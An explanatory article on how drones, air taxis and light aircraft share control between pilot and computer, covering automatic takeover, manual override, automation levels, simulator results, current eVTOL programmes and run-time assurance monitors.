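# Aircraft and drones that can take control from their pilot: designing and testing automatic takeover, manual override and the alternative of full automation

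## How an aircraft can share control with the person on board

Many small aircraft now carry a computer that can fly them. On some, a person steers and the computer takes over only when a collision or loss of control is close. On others, the computer flies from takeoff to landing, and the people on board may or may not be able to interrupt it. Designers face this choice for hobby drones, light aeroplanes and eVTOLs, which are electric aircraft that take off and land vertically and which several companies are developing as air taxis. They must decide who flies the aircraft, when control changes hands and how it is handed back.

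*Collision Prevention* describes how PX4, an open-source autopilot program, can stop a small multirotor, an aircraft with several propellers that each have their own motor, before it hits an obstacle. If a pilot on the ground holds the stick forward and steers the aircraft towards a building, a rangefinder measures the distance to the wall. The software divides the surroundings into 72 sectors, checks those in the half-circle towards which the pilot is steering, and lowers the permitted speed so that the aircraft can stop at a minimum distance set by the owner. The multirotor slows and then hovers, although the stick is still forward, and a notice on the ground-station screen shows that the feature is active. The aircraft responds to the stick again when the pilot steers back or along the wall.

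For a few seconds the computer took control from the pilot, which is called a *takeover*. This one was narrow because it covered only movement towards the wall. The *handback* is the return of control to the person afterwards. In an *override*, the person takes control from the machine or cancels what it is doing. The pilot of this multirotor can override by switching to a flight mode in which collision prevention does not work. The *safety margin* is the distance that the aircraft keeps in reserve, though in other designs it may be a time or a speed. A *pilot* here is the person responsible for flying, on board or remote, and anyone else on board is a passenger.

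### The stick as a request

In a conventional aeroplane, cables and rods connect the stick to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. A computer can take over only if a motor moves the same linkage, against the pilot's force on the stick if necessary. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors read the stick's position and a computer calculates the commands for the surfaces or motors, and the stick has no mechanical connection to them.

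A multirotor stays level only by changing the speed of each propeller many times a second. Nobody could do this by hand, so every ordinary multirotor is fly-by-wire. *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle* (Martos and Duerksen, 2026), a report for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the two sticks of a typical hobby drone. The left stick commands a rate of climb and a rate of turn, and the right stick commands a forward and a sideways speed. Centring the right stick commands zero speed, so the drone stops and hovers. The computer receives a number, such as five metres per second forward, and finds the thrust that produces it. To take over, the software replaces that number before the next stage of the program reads it, so the controls need no extra motor or clutch.

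Naser, Dorhout and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the National University of Singapore did the same with a car, as they describe in *A Parallel Autonomy Research Platform*. They spliced a circuit board into the cables between the driver's controls and the control units of a 2015 Toyota Prius V, without attaching anything to the steering wheel, pedals or gear lever. The board could pass the driver's inputs on unchanged, replace them with the computer's, or pass them on only under certain conditions. A fly-by-wire aircraft can do all three in software.

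If the car's electronics failed, the driver still had a mechanical steering column and hydraulic brakes, but a multirotor has no such backup. Martos and Duerksen argue against building a basic "raw" mode into the new computer-controlled aircraft, because for many of them it would mean developing an entirely new control system, no more reliable than the first and harder to fly. A pilot who overrides such an aircraft therefore still flies through its computer, and the override changes which part of the program responds to the stick.

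Stick movements can also command different things in different aircraft. In the V-22, a military aircraft with tilting rotors, the stick sets the position of the control surfaces when the rotors point forward. In the F-35B fighter at cruising speed, pushing the stick sideways commands a rate of roll, and centring it holds the bank. EZ-Fly, a scheme that NASA developed for people without flying experience, has a wheel like a car's. Turning the wheel commands a turn, pulling or pushing it commands a climb or descent, and the computer finds the necessary pitch and bank. With EZ-Fly, much of the flying is automatic even while a person steers, which makes it awkward to grade aircraft by their automation.

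### Warnings, limits and takeovers

A warning does not affect the controls, so it works only if the pilot reacts. With envelope protection, the aircraft follows the pilot's stick inputs only up to the edge of its envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. In a takeover, the machine selects a manoeuvre and flies it regardless of the pilot's stick inputs. For example, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) steers an aircraft away from terrain that it is about to hit.

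Martos and Duerksen list envelope protection and Auto-GCAS separately in the minimum equipment of one aircraft. The distinction is useful because envelope protection only limits the pilot, who still chooses the manoeuvre, so there is no control to hand back. For a system that takes control, such as Auto-GCAS, designers must decide when the takeover begins and how it ends. The rule for when to begin often takes the form of run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor checks a less trusted controller and switches to a safe backup.

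A system can choose between warning the pilot and taking over according to how confident it is. *CARPAL* (2020) describes a system for cars that predicts the driver's path and scores both that path and one of its own. The system takes over if the driver's path scores badly, its own scores well and confidence is high. If the driver's path scores badly but the prediction is uncertain, it only warns the driver. *Toward AI standardization* (2025), also about road vehicles, describes responses that escalate in stages. An "advisor" gives alerts, a "co-pilot" adds partial steering or speed control if the driver ignores them, and a "guardian" takes full control in an emergency and deactivates once the danger has passed. Working through the stages takes time, so an aircraft two seconds from a wall may have to go straight to full control.

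The multirotor approaching the building is a borderline case between a limit and a takeover. For most of the approach, the software only caps the speed. It can also steer the aircraft away from the commanded direction to find a clearer path, by up to 30 degrees at the setting that PX4 found to be a good balance in testing. According to the documentation, too large an angle may make the vehicle feel as if it slides in directions the operator did not command. If every range sensor stops reporting for more than half a second, the software sets the horizontal speed to zero. After five seconds it switches the aircraft to Hold mode, where it stays until the pilot turns the feature off or selects another mode. This is a takeover caused by missing data, and it can happen with no obstacle nearby.

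### Who flies the trip

Over a whole flight, a person and a machine can divide the work in four ways.

- **The person flies and the machine guards.** The pilot steers throughout, and the machine acts only when the safety margin is about to run out.
- **The machine flies and the person on board can override.** The person may change the route, stop the flight or, in some designs, steer.
- **The machine flies under a remote supervisor.** Nobody on board can steer, but somebody on the ground can give orders, as with the two-seat passenger aircraft of the Chinese company EHang.
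- **The machine flies alone.** Nobody on board or on the ground can intervene during the flight.

*Shared control* means that both a person and a machine can steer the same aircraft. *Full automation* means that the machine flies the whole trip and nobody on board can steer, with or without a remote supervisor. An aircraft with a manual override can belong to either category. If the only override is a button that makes the aircraft land, the aircraft is fully automated, because the button does not let anyone steer.

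Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Special requirements for light-sport category aircraft with simplified flight controls*, a manufacturer may now designate an aircraft as having simplified flight controls if automation controls its flight path and power, and the pilot has no primary flight controls and can only intervene. The design must prevent loss of control in likely circumstances, whatever the pilot does. It must also let the pilot discontinue or alter the flight quickly and safely, with protection against doing so by accident. According to the FAA's *MOSAIC Fact Sheet*, pilots at any certification level may fly one of these aircraft once they have training and an endorsement for the model.

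The wording confused the industry, The Air Current reported. Manufacturers had spent decades on simplified controls that let a pilot command a climb, descent or change in speed. Whether such an aircraft qualifies depends on whether a stick that commands a climb counts as a "primary flight control", and the rule's short text leaves this unclear.

### Why automation levels do not separate the arrangements

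The FAA convened a committee in 2021 to recommend rules for drones that fly beyond the pilot's line of sight. The committee graded aircraft into four levels of automation. The table gives Martos and Duerksen's summary of each level, the designs they match to it, and the arrangements it can contain.

| Level | The human's part | Matching design | Arrangements it can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directly controls the aerodynamic surfaces; automatic hover and return-to-home are possible | Radio-control-style controls and round dials | Person flies, with or without a machine guard |
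| 2 | Monitors a mostly automated flight and directs route, altitude and contingencies through software | Modern electronic cockpit with F-35-style controls, envelope protection and Auto-GCAS | Person flies and machine guards; machine flies and person on board can override |
| 3 | Need not be involved, but may intervene to direct operational changes; typically supervises many flights | EZ-Fly with integrated display and navigation | Machine flies and person on board can override; machine flies under a remote supervisor |
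| 4 | Generally cannot intervene in an individual flight | The same, plus an aircraft that can change its own path | Machine flies under a remote supervisor; machine flies alone |

The first arrangement is found at Levels 1 and 2, the second at Levels 2 and 3, and the third at Levels 3 and 4. Auto-GCAS doesn't change an aircraft's level, because the definition of Level 2 doesn't depend on whether the machine can take control from the pilot. EZ-Fly is at Level 3, where the flight needs no human, although the person on board can turn the wheel and go sightseeing. The Level 4 design still accepts a new flight plan from a human. The FAA's UAS BVLOS Aviation Rulemaking Committee was stricter in its own definition, in the *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022), which makes no provision for human intervention at Level 4 and calls that level a future state.

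The multirotor at the building doesn't fit any of the levels. Level 1 requires aerodynamic surfaces that the pilot controls directly, and the multirotor has none. Level 2 describes a mostly automated flight, which hardly fits one that a person steers by hand from start to finish.

The committee wrote these definitions for uncrewed aircraft, largely to decide how much training a remote pilot needs, so it makes sense that they ask how much of the work the human does. The levels do not record whether anyone is on board, or whose command prevails when person and machine disagree. The scale for cars has the same gap. In Mobility Engineering's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*, Ryan Eustice of Toyota Research Institute said the company's Guardian system does not really map onto the zero-to-five scale of the engineering body SAE. Naser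 and colleagues nicknamed their own arrangement "level 2.99".

The FAA's August 2025 proposed rule for these drone flights leaves less room for sharing control than the committee's levels did. It would not let drones carry people, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). In October 2025, DLA Piper (2025) reported industry objections to the rule's prohibition on manual pilot control. Such a prohibition would rule out the first arrangement, in which a machine guards a human's steering. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal rules, has had the final version since 10 July 2026, and the FAA has until 7 December to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

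### From the autopilot to parallel autonomy

The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic autopilot in 1914. Autopilots of this kind hold the settings the pilot has chosen and fly the aircraft only when the pilot has switched them on. Airbus calls this automation, and reserves the word autonomy for systems that can also respond to unexpected hazards. Fly-by-wire later made it practical to block a pilot's commands. The Airbus A320, which entered airline service in 1988, brought computer-enforced limits on bank, pitch and speed to ordinary passenger flights. These limits apply to the aircraft's own motion and do not prevent a pilot from flying into a hillside.

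In an April 2016 keynote, Gill Pratt, then head of Toyota Research Institute, described a more active partner under the name "parallel autonomy" (Toyota Research Institute, *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt Delivers Keynote at 2016 GPU Technology Conference*, 2016). He compared three ways for two agents to work together. In series autonomy, one gives an order and the other carries it out. In interleaved autonomy, they take turns, like a pilot and co-pilot. In parallel autonomy, both act at once, like a parent and child holding the same golf club.

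The idea came from research that Pratt had run at DARPA, the US military research agency. A woman with quadriplegia controlled a robot arm through a brain implant but could not place a cube in a box unaided. When software inferred her intention and added small forces, she succeeded every time and could not tell when the help was on. This result comes from one patient. In aviation, pilots are more likely to accept a system that lets them still feel in control, but they cannot judge when to override it if they cannot tell that it is acting.

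Pratt argued that a "guardian angel" in cars has to meet a lower standard than a machine chauffeur, which must handle every situation before anyone can use it. A guardian would act far less than 1 percent of the time with a normal driver and, like anti-lock brakes, only has to avoid making things worse. Naser and colleagues, who received funding from Pratt's institute, added that a guardian can always do nothing when it is uncertain, and so should be no worse than the driver alone. This holds only if the system can detect when it is uncertain. A guardian that takes over with high confidence from a pilot who was safe can cause an accident that the pilot would not have had. Pratt also conceded that a guardian does not help people who cannot drive at all; they need a chauffeur system.

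Five of the researchers who converted the Prius also expressed the idea as an optimisation problem in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues). The computer repeatedly plans a short distance ahead, departing as little as possible from what the human asks. In simplified form, if the human's command is *u*ₕ, the computer chooses the command *u* that minimises |*u* − *u*ₕ| while keeping the resulting path clear of obstacles. When the human's command is safe, the two are equal and the machine has no effect. Near an obstacle, a small correction feels to the human like a limit. If every safe path is far from what the human asked for, the same calculation produces a takeover.

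By 2019 Toyota was describing Guardian as a near-seamless blend of driver and machine, inspired by modern fighter jets, in which a flight computer translates the pilot's intent and keeps the aircraft inside a safe envelope. *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea back to aviation with Air-Guardian, which was tested in a simulator and on a small quadrotor. Toyota considered the car the harder case, because its safe envelope depends on what the vehicle perceives and predicts around it as well as on its own dynamics. The same is true of a drone or air taxi flying among buildings. PX4's default response is to forbid movement in any direction for which the aircraft has no sensor data.

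## Deciding whether a person should fly at all

Designing an aircraft to fly without a pilot eliminates a common cause of accidents, saves a salary and frees a seat, but it also removes the only person on board whose job is to notice what the sensors miss. Much of the disagreement over whether to keep a pilot concerns how monitoring a machine that almost never fails affects a person.

### The case for full automation

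The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a US pilots' organisation, has for years attributed about seven in ten accidents in privately flown light aeroplanes to the pilot. Martos and Duerksen found in earlier work for NASA that the rate of pilot-error accidents in single-pilot aircraft has levelled off, even though training has improved. If better training no longer lowers the rate, the obvious next step is to move tasks from the pilot to the machine. But the accident figures overstate the benefit of doing this, because nobody counts the flights on which a pilot noticed a fault and dealt with it.

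Martos and Duerksen also think there are too few pilots for a successful air-taxi industry, largely because training them to commercial standard costs so much. A pilot takes up a seat as well. According to Case, in *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight*, the US company Joby designed its electric air taxi for a pilot and four passengers. If a fifth passenger took the pilot's seat, the cost per passenger would fall by a fifth, or by half on a two-seat aircraft, not counting the saving on the pilot's salary.

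A pilot might still be worth the money as a dependable backup. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is hard to achieve in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the difficult ones. The operator must also monitor the automation, although experiments had already shown that people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Their manual skill also fades from lack of use. When the automation fails, the operator has to take control in unusual conditions, and needs more skill than someone who works by hand every day. The problem gets worse as automation improves, because the operator practises less often.

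Later evidence from aviation supports most of this. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, who had been monitoring a routine cruise, misunderstood what was happening and held the aircraft in a stall until it hit the water less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. In a study published in 2014, Steve Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that some skills had declined more than others. The pilots could still steer by instruments fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, planning the next step and recognising a failed instrument. A backup pilot needs these skills first, because steering cannot help until the pilot has worked out what is wrong.

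Zach Lovering ran Vahana, an air-taxi project at A3, Airbus' Silicon Valley outpost. In Vertical's *Vahana eVTOL aims for ‘direct to autonomy’*, he called the gradual route, with a safety pilot as backup, a dead end. The pilot would do almost nothing for 99 percent of the job and then have to react in time to a failure that the engineers had not predicted. Lovering did not see how anyone could train for that. The company would also have to build an interface that reports errors to the pilot and allows for lapses of attention, which he expected to be harder and more expensive than building full automation from the start. To limit risk, he proposed starting on simple routes that the automation could already handle and adding harder ones as it proved reliable. Airbus ended Vahana in 2019, before anyone had flown in one of its aircraft.

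Training time supports the same conclusion. Martos and Duerksen observe that automation often adds to a pilot's training, because the pilot must learn both the automatic system and the manual one it supplements. Automation reduces training only when it is reliable enough for regulators to accept it as the primary or only system. For the subjects that take the most time, they estimate that conventional instruction takes 48 hours on the ground and 80 in flight. With F-35-style controls and a set of automatic features, they estimate 26.5 and 54.5 hours, so a pilot would still need 81 hours of instruction in those subjects.

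Lovering's argument is strongest against having a pilot supervise a machine. It is much weaker when the pilot steers and the machine guards, because the pilot is then always busy and the computer, which does not get bored, does the watching. But a guardian leaves the pilot's salary, the seat and most of the training in place, so it answers the argument about attention but not the one about cost.

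### The case for keeping a pilot

Ackerman, in *An Autonomous Passenger Drone Seems Like a Terrible Idea*, objected to Dubai's 2017 plan for an air-taxi service using the EHang 184, a single-seat drone supervised over a 4G mobile connection. An aircraft in trouble has to stay in the air until it reaches somewhere to land, whereas an autonomous car can pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road.

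An aeroplane without power can glide, and a helicopter can descend with its rotor turning freely, so a skilled pilot has a reasonable chance of landing either one. A multirotor can do neither. Ackerman conceded that even an experienced drone pilot could do nothing after a total motor or software failure, but he still wanted a trained pilot on board, along with many separate motors and a parachute. Separate motors help when some fail, but after a total loss of power only the parachute could help, and it would not guarantee survival. A pilot would be more useful when the aircraft can still fly but should not continue the trip as planned, for instance because there is smoke in the cabin or a crowd on the landing pad.

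Designers cannot program a specific response to a failure they did not foresee. Nobody can train a backup pilot for one either, which Lovering used as an argument against having a backup pilot, but a person can sometimes improvise. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 shortly after it left New York. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, who had nearly 20,000 hours of experience, judged that he could not reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the engines failed. All 155 people survived. An air-taxi company that saves money by hiring people with little training should not expect the same from them.

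Ackerman also doubted that the EHang 184 could detect other aircraft, since he could find no sensors on it for that purpose. This objection is weaker for current aircraft. According to New Atlas' *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed*, the Cessna that Joby flew across the United States in September 2026 had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. However, extra sensors cannot guarantee that the software will recognise everything they detect.

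His last point was that if the 4G connection failed, the drone would have to fly itself on poor sensors or give control to a passenger who probably had no idea what to do. A fully automated aircraft therefore has to be able to finish the flight or land safely without its supervisor, who can add safety only while the connection works.

### Three pilots and three beginners in a simulator

Martos and Duerksen compared a pilot's response with an automatic one in a simulator study completed for the FAA in January 2026. They built a ground control station for a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. The aircraft weighed about as much as a Bell 206 helicopter, took off on rotors and cruised on a wing. Three licensed pilots flew it with F-35-style controls and a display like those in modern light aircraft. They had roughly 315, 4,000 and 7,600 flight hours, and none had experience with vertical takeoff.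 Three people who had never handled the controls of an aircraft, a drone or a flight simulator flew it with EZ-Fly, the more automated system, which has a steering wheel.

Everyone attended a ground school and practised a circuit around the landing site until they felt comfortable. They then went through four scenarios in the same order: a loading calculation, an instrument approach, a battery cooling failure and a battery pack failure.

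**Loading.** An aircraft is hard to control if its load puts the centre of gravity too far from the middle. The researchers asked the pilots, without warning, to calculate the balance with a pencil, paper and a simple calculator, as candidates do in the FAA's written tests. All three had learned the method for their licences but now used apps, and all three failed. EZ-Fly did the calculation itself and prevented takeoff while the aircraft was out of balance. The beginners used the display to tell the simulator operator where to move the load until the aircraft was within limits. The pilots' failure is a good example of the skill loss Bainbridge described, but the two groups' results can't be compared directly because their tasks were different.

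For the instrument approach, the researchers put a Mirage fighter on the runway and removed it once the participant had reported it. Automation flew the first part for both groups. After the missed approach point, where a crew that cannot see the runway must abandon the landing, the pilots had to disconnect the autopilot and land by hand, while EZ-Fly continued to fly the beginners' aircraft.

All three beginners noticed the fighter in time. Two of the pilots did, and the third saw it only on the downward-facing camera while flying over it. One beginner stopped the approach before the researchers could remove the fighter, so they measured that person's practice approach instead. The aircraft stayed closer to the planned path under EZ-Fly, and all three beginners finished at exactly the requested height of 10 feet, as did one of the pilots. There was no wind. In the hover, nobody in either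 group could hold position within two feet, so the researchers relaxed that standard. Both groups also had to turn to the runway heading and hold it by hand, which was one of the few measured tasks that the beginners flew themselves. Everyone stayed within the ten degrees that the FAA allows helicopter pilots.

**Battery cooling failure.** Once the cooling stopped, the simulated battery heated up, and at 70 degrees Celsius the system shut down every rotor to prevent a fire. The researchers gave pilots about 30 seconds to react and tested landings inside and outside a window of four to five minutes. They wanted a pilot who reacted wrongly to be unlikely to reach the landing site.

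All three pilots saw a yellow "Battery Temp" message and eventually turned back, but they took longer than 30 seconds to decide and none reached the site. The display did not show how fast the temperature was rising or how much time was left. Two of the pilots had considerable experience with airliners, where an amber message means no immediate action is necessary. By the time the warning turned red, it was too late. EZ-Fly turned the aircraft back automatically, and all three beginners got home.

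**Battery pack failure.** This time the pilots received a red "Battery Fail" message and returned immediately. They landed along the runway like an aeroplane, which avoided hovering and the heavy power it uses. EZ-Fly again flew the beginners back, so all six aircraft returned safely. Martos and Duerksen think the failure the pilots had just experienced probably influenced their decisions.

According to the study's abstract, the people without flying experience flew more safely and precisely than the pilots. But the beginners used EZ-Fly and the pilots used F-35-style controls, so the results cannot show whether the people or the controls made the difference. To tell, the researchers would also have had to test pilots on EZ-Fly and beginners on the F-35-style controls. During preparation, they had confirmed that EZ-Fly could bring the aircraft home in both battery failures and that nothing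 the operator did would affect its performance. The beginners therefore had almost no way to fail those scenarios, and licensed pilots using EZ-Fly would presumably have done just as well.

The warning display is another possible explanation. With a countdown or an early red light, the pilots might have turned back in time. The groups, with three people each, are also too small for a difference such as one missed aircraft on a runway to mean much. The battery scenarios support a narrower conclusion, that when designers have foreseen a failure and know the right response, it is safer for the aircraft to carry out that response than to show an ambiguous warning and wait, but they provide no evidence about failures that nobody foresaw.

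### Flying the approach and approving the landing

Martos and Duerksen also argue that on a fly-by-wire aircraft whose navigation is part of the flight controls, letting the pilot fly an instrument approach by hand in poor visibility only adds opportunities for error.

They argue that such an aircraft already needs a control system, motion sensors and navigation equipment that are all reliable enough for the flight to depend on. In a manual approach, the navigation equipment calculates the path, a display shows it, and the pilot moves the controls to follow it, so the pilot is acting as a connection between two computers. If the designer connects the computers directly, that connection can be as reliable as the parts at either end. If one of those parts fails, a pilot who depends on the same parts cannot save the approach. With a direct connection, the designer could also remove the guidance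 display, and pilots would no longer have to learn to follow it. Instrument approaches take up 25.5 of the 80 flight hours in the conventional training estimate, more than any other subject.

Their experiment did not test this claim, because nobody flew that part of the approach by hand. The argument holds where the direct connection meets the standard of the flight controls. Most autopilots in light aircraft do not meet that standard, so pilots must still learn to recognise when the autopilot goes wrong. A pilot flying by hand would not catch an error in the navigation data either, since the display would show the same wrong guidance, but might notice it by looking outside.

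Martos and Duerksen recommend that a person approve every landing when the aircraft is about 50 feet up, even if it normally lands itself, because databases and remote sensors may miss hazards in the landing zone. This person could be a pilot or trained passenger looking through a window, a remote pilot watching a camera, or an observer on the ground.

The approval has to come quickly. An aircraft descending at 300 feet a minute covers the last 50 feet in ten seconds, which is all the time the person has to look, decide and answer. In the simulator, everyone spent more than half of the final approach looking at the main flight display, and some spent close to 90 percent. That display did not show the fighter on the runway. Asking for approval will not help much if the person is looking at the wrong screen, so the aircraft should show them the landing zone at the right moment.

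A remote pilot can approve a landing only while the radio link works. An observer at the landing site has a shorter and perhaps more dependable link, but the operator would need an observer at every site, including emergency sites. For an air taxi without a pilot, the recommendation for human approval therefore brings back some of the staff costs that full automation was meant to remove.

### Who can steer the aircraft of late 2026

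Companies have made different choices, as the table shows.

| Aircraft | On board | Who can steer | Who can stop or redirect the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHang EH216-S | Up to two passengers | Nobody on board | Crew on the ground |
| Wisk Generation 6 | Passengers only | Nobody on board | Supervisor on the ground |
| Joby's modified Cessna Caravan | Safety pilot | Safety pilot, by override | Safety pilot, or a pilot on the ground |
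| Joby and Archer air taxis | Pilot and up to four passengers | Pilot | Pilot |
| LIFT Hexa, Pivotal Helix, Jetson ONE | One person | That person, through a computer | That person, who can also release a parachute |
| Helicopters with Skyryse controls | Pilot and passengers | Pilot, through a computer | Pilot |

**EHang.** The EH216-S has the longest record of flights without a pilot on board. China's aviation authority has certified its design and production, and has licensed two operators. In June, EHang (2026) reported that the two operators had made more than 3,000 flights since March 2025 without an accident. In *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026), a company executive said the aircraft had completed over 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in the city of Hefei by September. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) gives a total of nearly 100,000 flights in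 23 countries, but doesn't separate flights that carried people from empty ones.

These are the company's own figures, and the flights have been simple. In August, after 17 months of trial operations in Guangzhou and Hefei, EHang was still moving from flights at a single site to routes between two places, and its first such route was in internal testing (EHang, 2026). A demonstration in Japan in November carried one passenger 380 metres along a runway on a pre-programmed route, according to Africanews' *Japan*. EHang is in effect doing what Lovering proposed, which is to restrict flights until the aircraft has been shown to be safe. Its record is still little evidence of how the aircraft would perform in busy airspace or at unfamiliar landing sites. Even on these routes, 3,000 flights without an accident would not rule out an accident rate of one in a thousand flights.

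The operators still cannot sell tickets to the public. On an earnings call, EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, attributed the latest delay to a serious accident in late June involving a light sport aircraft with a pilot on board (吴, 2026, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*). The accident had no direct connection with EHang, but it made regulators more cautious about small aircraft in general.

**Wisk**, a Boeing subsidiary, is at an earlier stage. Its Generation 6 is the first autonomous passenger aircraft put forward for certification in the United States, according to Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026). Tests began in mid-December 2025. Ryan's *Second Wisk Gen 6 Aircraft Begins Flight Testing* reported that Wisk had not yet made the change from hovering to flying on the wing when a second aircraft joined the tests. Military & Aerospace Electronics'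 *Wisk expands autonomous eVTOL testing with second Generation 6 aircraft* calls this change one of the most demanding parts of eVTOL development. In November 2026 Wisk opened a landing pad in Hollister, California, where it will practise landing without GPS and navigating in low visibility, according to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026). In a federal pilot programme in Texas, Wisk plans to begin in dedicated areas, continue on dedicated routes among other traffic, and only then fly the Generation 6 frequently.

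Wisk's business depends on how many aircraft one supervisor can handle. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a simulation, run by Wisk and NASA, of one ground operator in charge of three aircraft on instrument routes around San Francisco Bay. *NASA, Boeing's Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* (Daleo, 2026) presents this as the way to operate autonomous aircraft on a large scale. Three aircraft per operator would cut the labour cost of each flight to about a third of that with one operator per aircraft. Bainbridge's problem would remain, because the supervisor would still be watching machines that rarely fail. If one did fail, the supervisor would also have to work out which aircraft needed help and leave the other two unattended while dealing with it.

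In September 2026 Joby flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina in stages. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the onboard safety pilot made no control inputs. The aircraft taxied, took off, flew around thunderstorms and landed by itself. A pilot on the ground, up to 2,323 miles away, remained in charge, could change the flight plan and spoke to air traffic control. Joby has recorded more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours with the system, according to Case.

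Joby calls this the first autonomous flight across the country, though New Atlas notes that FAA rules required a qualified safety pilot on board. That pilot could have steered at any time, so the flight was an example of shared control. It is still useful evidence, because the pilot never needed the override, even at airports that were new to the system. Joby would need flights on which something went wrong to learn how good a backup the pilot was.

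**Piloted air taxis.** Joby's air taxi and Archer's Midnight have a pilot on board who flies through a fly-by-wire computer. Keeping a pilot on board appeals to companies largely because they can use much of the existing system of licences and air traffic control. The FAA has finished updating its rules so that powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and cruise on wings, can operate in US airspace, according to the FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility*. Joby lost a prototype in California in 2022, during a test flight that a pilot was controlling from the ground. Nobody was on board and nobody was hurt.

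**Single-seaters and simplified helicopters.** The Hexa, Helix and Jetson ONE are small electric aircraft that an owner or customer flies with joysticks. A computer keeps them stable, and they can hover when the person lets go. In the United States they fly as ultralights, which require neither a pilot's licence nor a certified design. The rules allow only one occupant and limit flights to recreation away from crowded areas. Martos and Duerksen point out that several makers in this category have adopted variations of EZ-Fly without a manual backup. Owners do not have to report how much they fly, so nobody can calculate a reliable accident rate. Skyryse applies a similar idea to ordinary helicopters, replacing their mechanical controls with a stick, touchscreens and a flight computer.

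In these aircraft, a person steers and the machine makes steering easy. This is reasonable when someone flies for pleasure, since full automation would take away the reason for the trip. It is less suitable for transport, where the person in the seat may not want to steer and people on the ground have not agreed to the risk.

### Trade-offs

The next table compares the arrangements that these aircraft represent. The entries on weight assume aircraft of similar size.

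| | Pilot flies, machine guards | Machine flies, person on board can override | Machine flies under a remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | The pilot must learn to fly, though simplified controls shorten the course | Longest if the pilot must master both the automation and manual flying; short if the override only changes the route or lands | None for passengers beyond a briefing; the ground crew need their own training |
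| **Weight** | Pilot, seat and controls, plus sensors for the guard; motors as well if the controls are mechanical | Pilot, seat and controls, plus everything the aircraft needs to fly itself | No pilot or cockpit controls, but more sensors, computers and radios, with spares for those that must not fail |
| **Cost** | One salary and one seat on every flight | The same, plus the development of full automation and of an interface for the pilot | No seat lost, and perhaps several aircraft per supervisor; the automation must be able to handle the whole trip before service begins |
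| **New failure modes** | The machine takes control when it should not, or fails to when it should | An inattentive pilot overrides too late, or overrides a machine that was right | Nobody on board can correct a sensor or software error; a supervisor may miss a problem on one of several aircraft |
| **Radio link** | Not needed to control the aircraft | Not needed to control it if the person on board can land it | Needed for orders and remote landing approval; the aircraft must be able to land safely without it |

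## Setting the safety margin and the moment of takeover

A machine that takes control too early interrupts pilots who were in no danger, while one that takes control too late cannot prevent the crash. The latest safe moment depends on how much distance or time the recovery will need, which an onboard computer can calculate many times a second. Designers have to make sure this calculation is more trustworthy than the pilot or autopilot it can override, which is the purpose of run-time assurance.

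### The parts of a run-time assurance system

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269, 2021) sets out a general architecture. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it for drones but expects that parts of it may suit crewed aircraft. The standard allows a human to be either the controller that the system monitors or the backup.

The standard's term for the monitored controller is a "complex function". It can be anything that has not passed aviation's accepted design checks, such as a machine-learning autopilot or a component from the car industry. It can also be a pilot, as in ASTM's example of a system that prevents collisions with the ground. ASTM calls the pilot the "unassured function" in that example because even a licensed pilot is occasionally disoriented or incapacitated.

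In flight, the parts work in this order:

1. The *input manager* collects data from sensors and maps, rejects impossible values and checks whether the measurements agree with each other.
2. The *safety monitor* compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the commands of the pilot or autopilot, with a trigger threshold.
3. Below the threshold, a switch passes those commands on to the aircraft unchanged.
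4. Once the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a *recovery function*, such as braking to a hover, and the switch passes on its commands instead. The switch never mixes two sources.
5. When the danger has passed, the monitor may return control.

The threshold is separate from the limit that the aircraft must never cross. For a drone approaching a wall, the limit might be two metres from the bricks and the threshold much further out. Crossing the threshold is an ordinary event that starts a recovery, but if the aircraft crosses the limit, the whole system has failed. Between the two, the recovery function may bring the aircraft back and return control to the pilot, or it may keep the aircraft safe without ever returning control, as when a drone hovers in front of the wall while its pilot holds the stick forward.

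The approach comes from control engineering. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to work in the late 1990s and to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, who described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". Engineers cannot test every decision a pilot or a neural network might make, but they can check a short program that calculates a stopping distance. A monitor as complicated as the autopilot would be just as hard to verify, and its mistakes would add to the autopilot's. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore hold the monitor, switch and recovery function to the level of assurance the complex function would otherwise have needed. If an autopilot's failure could kill everyone on board, those three parts must meet the strictest level, but the autopilot need not.

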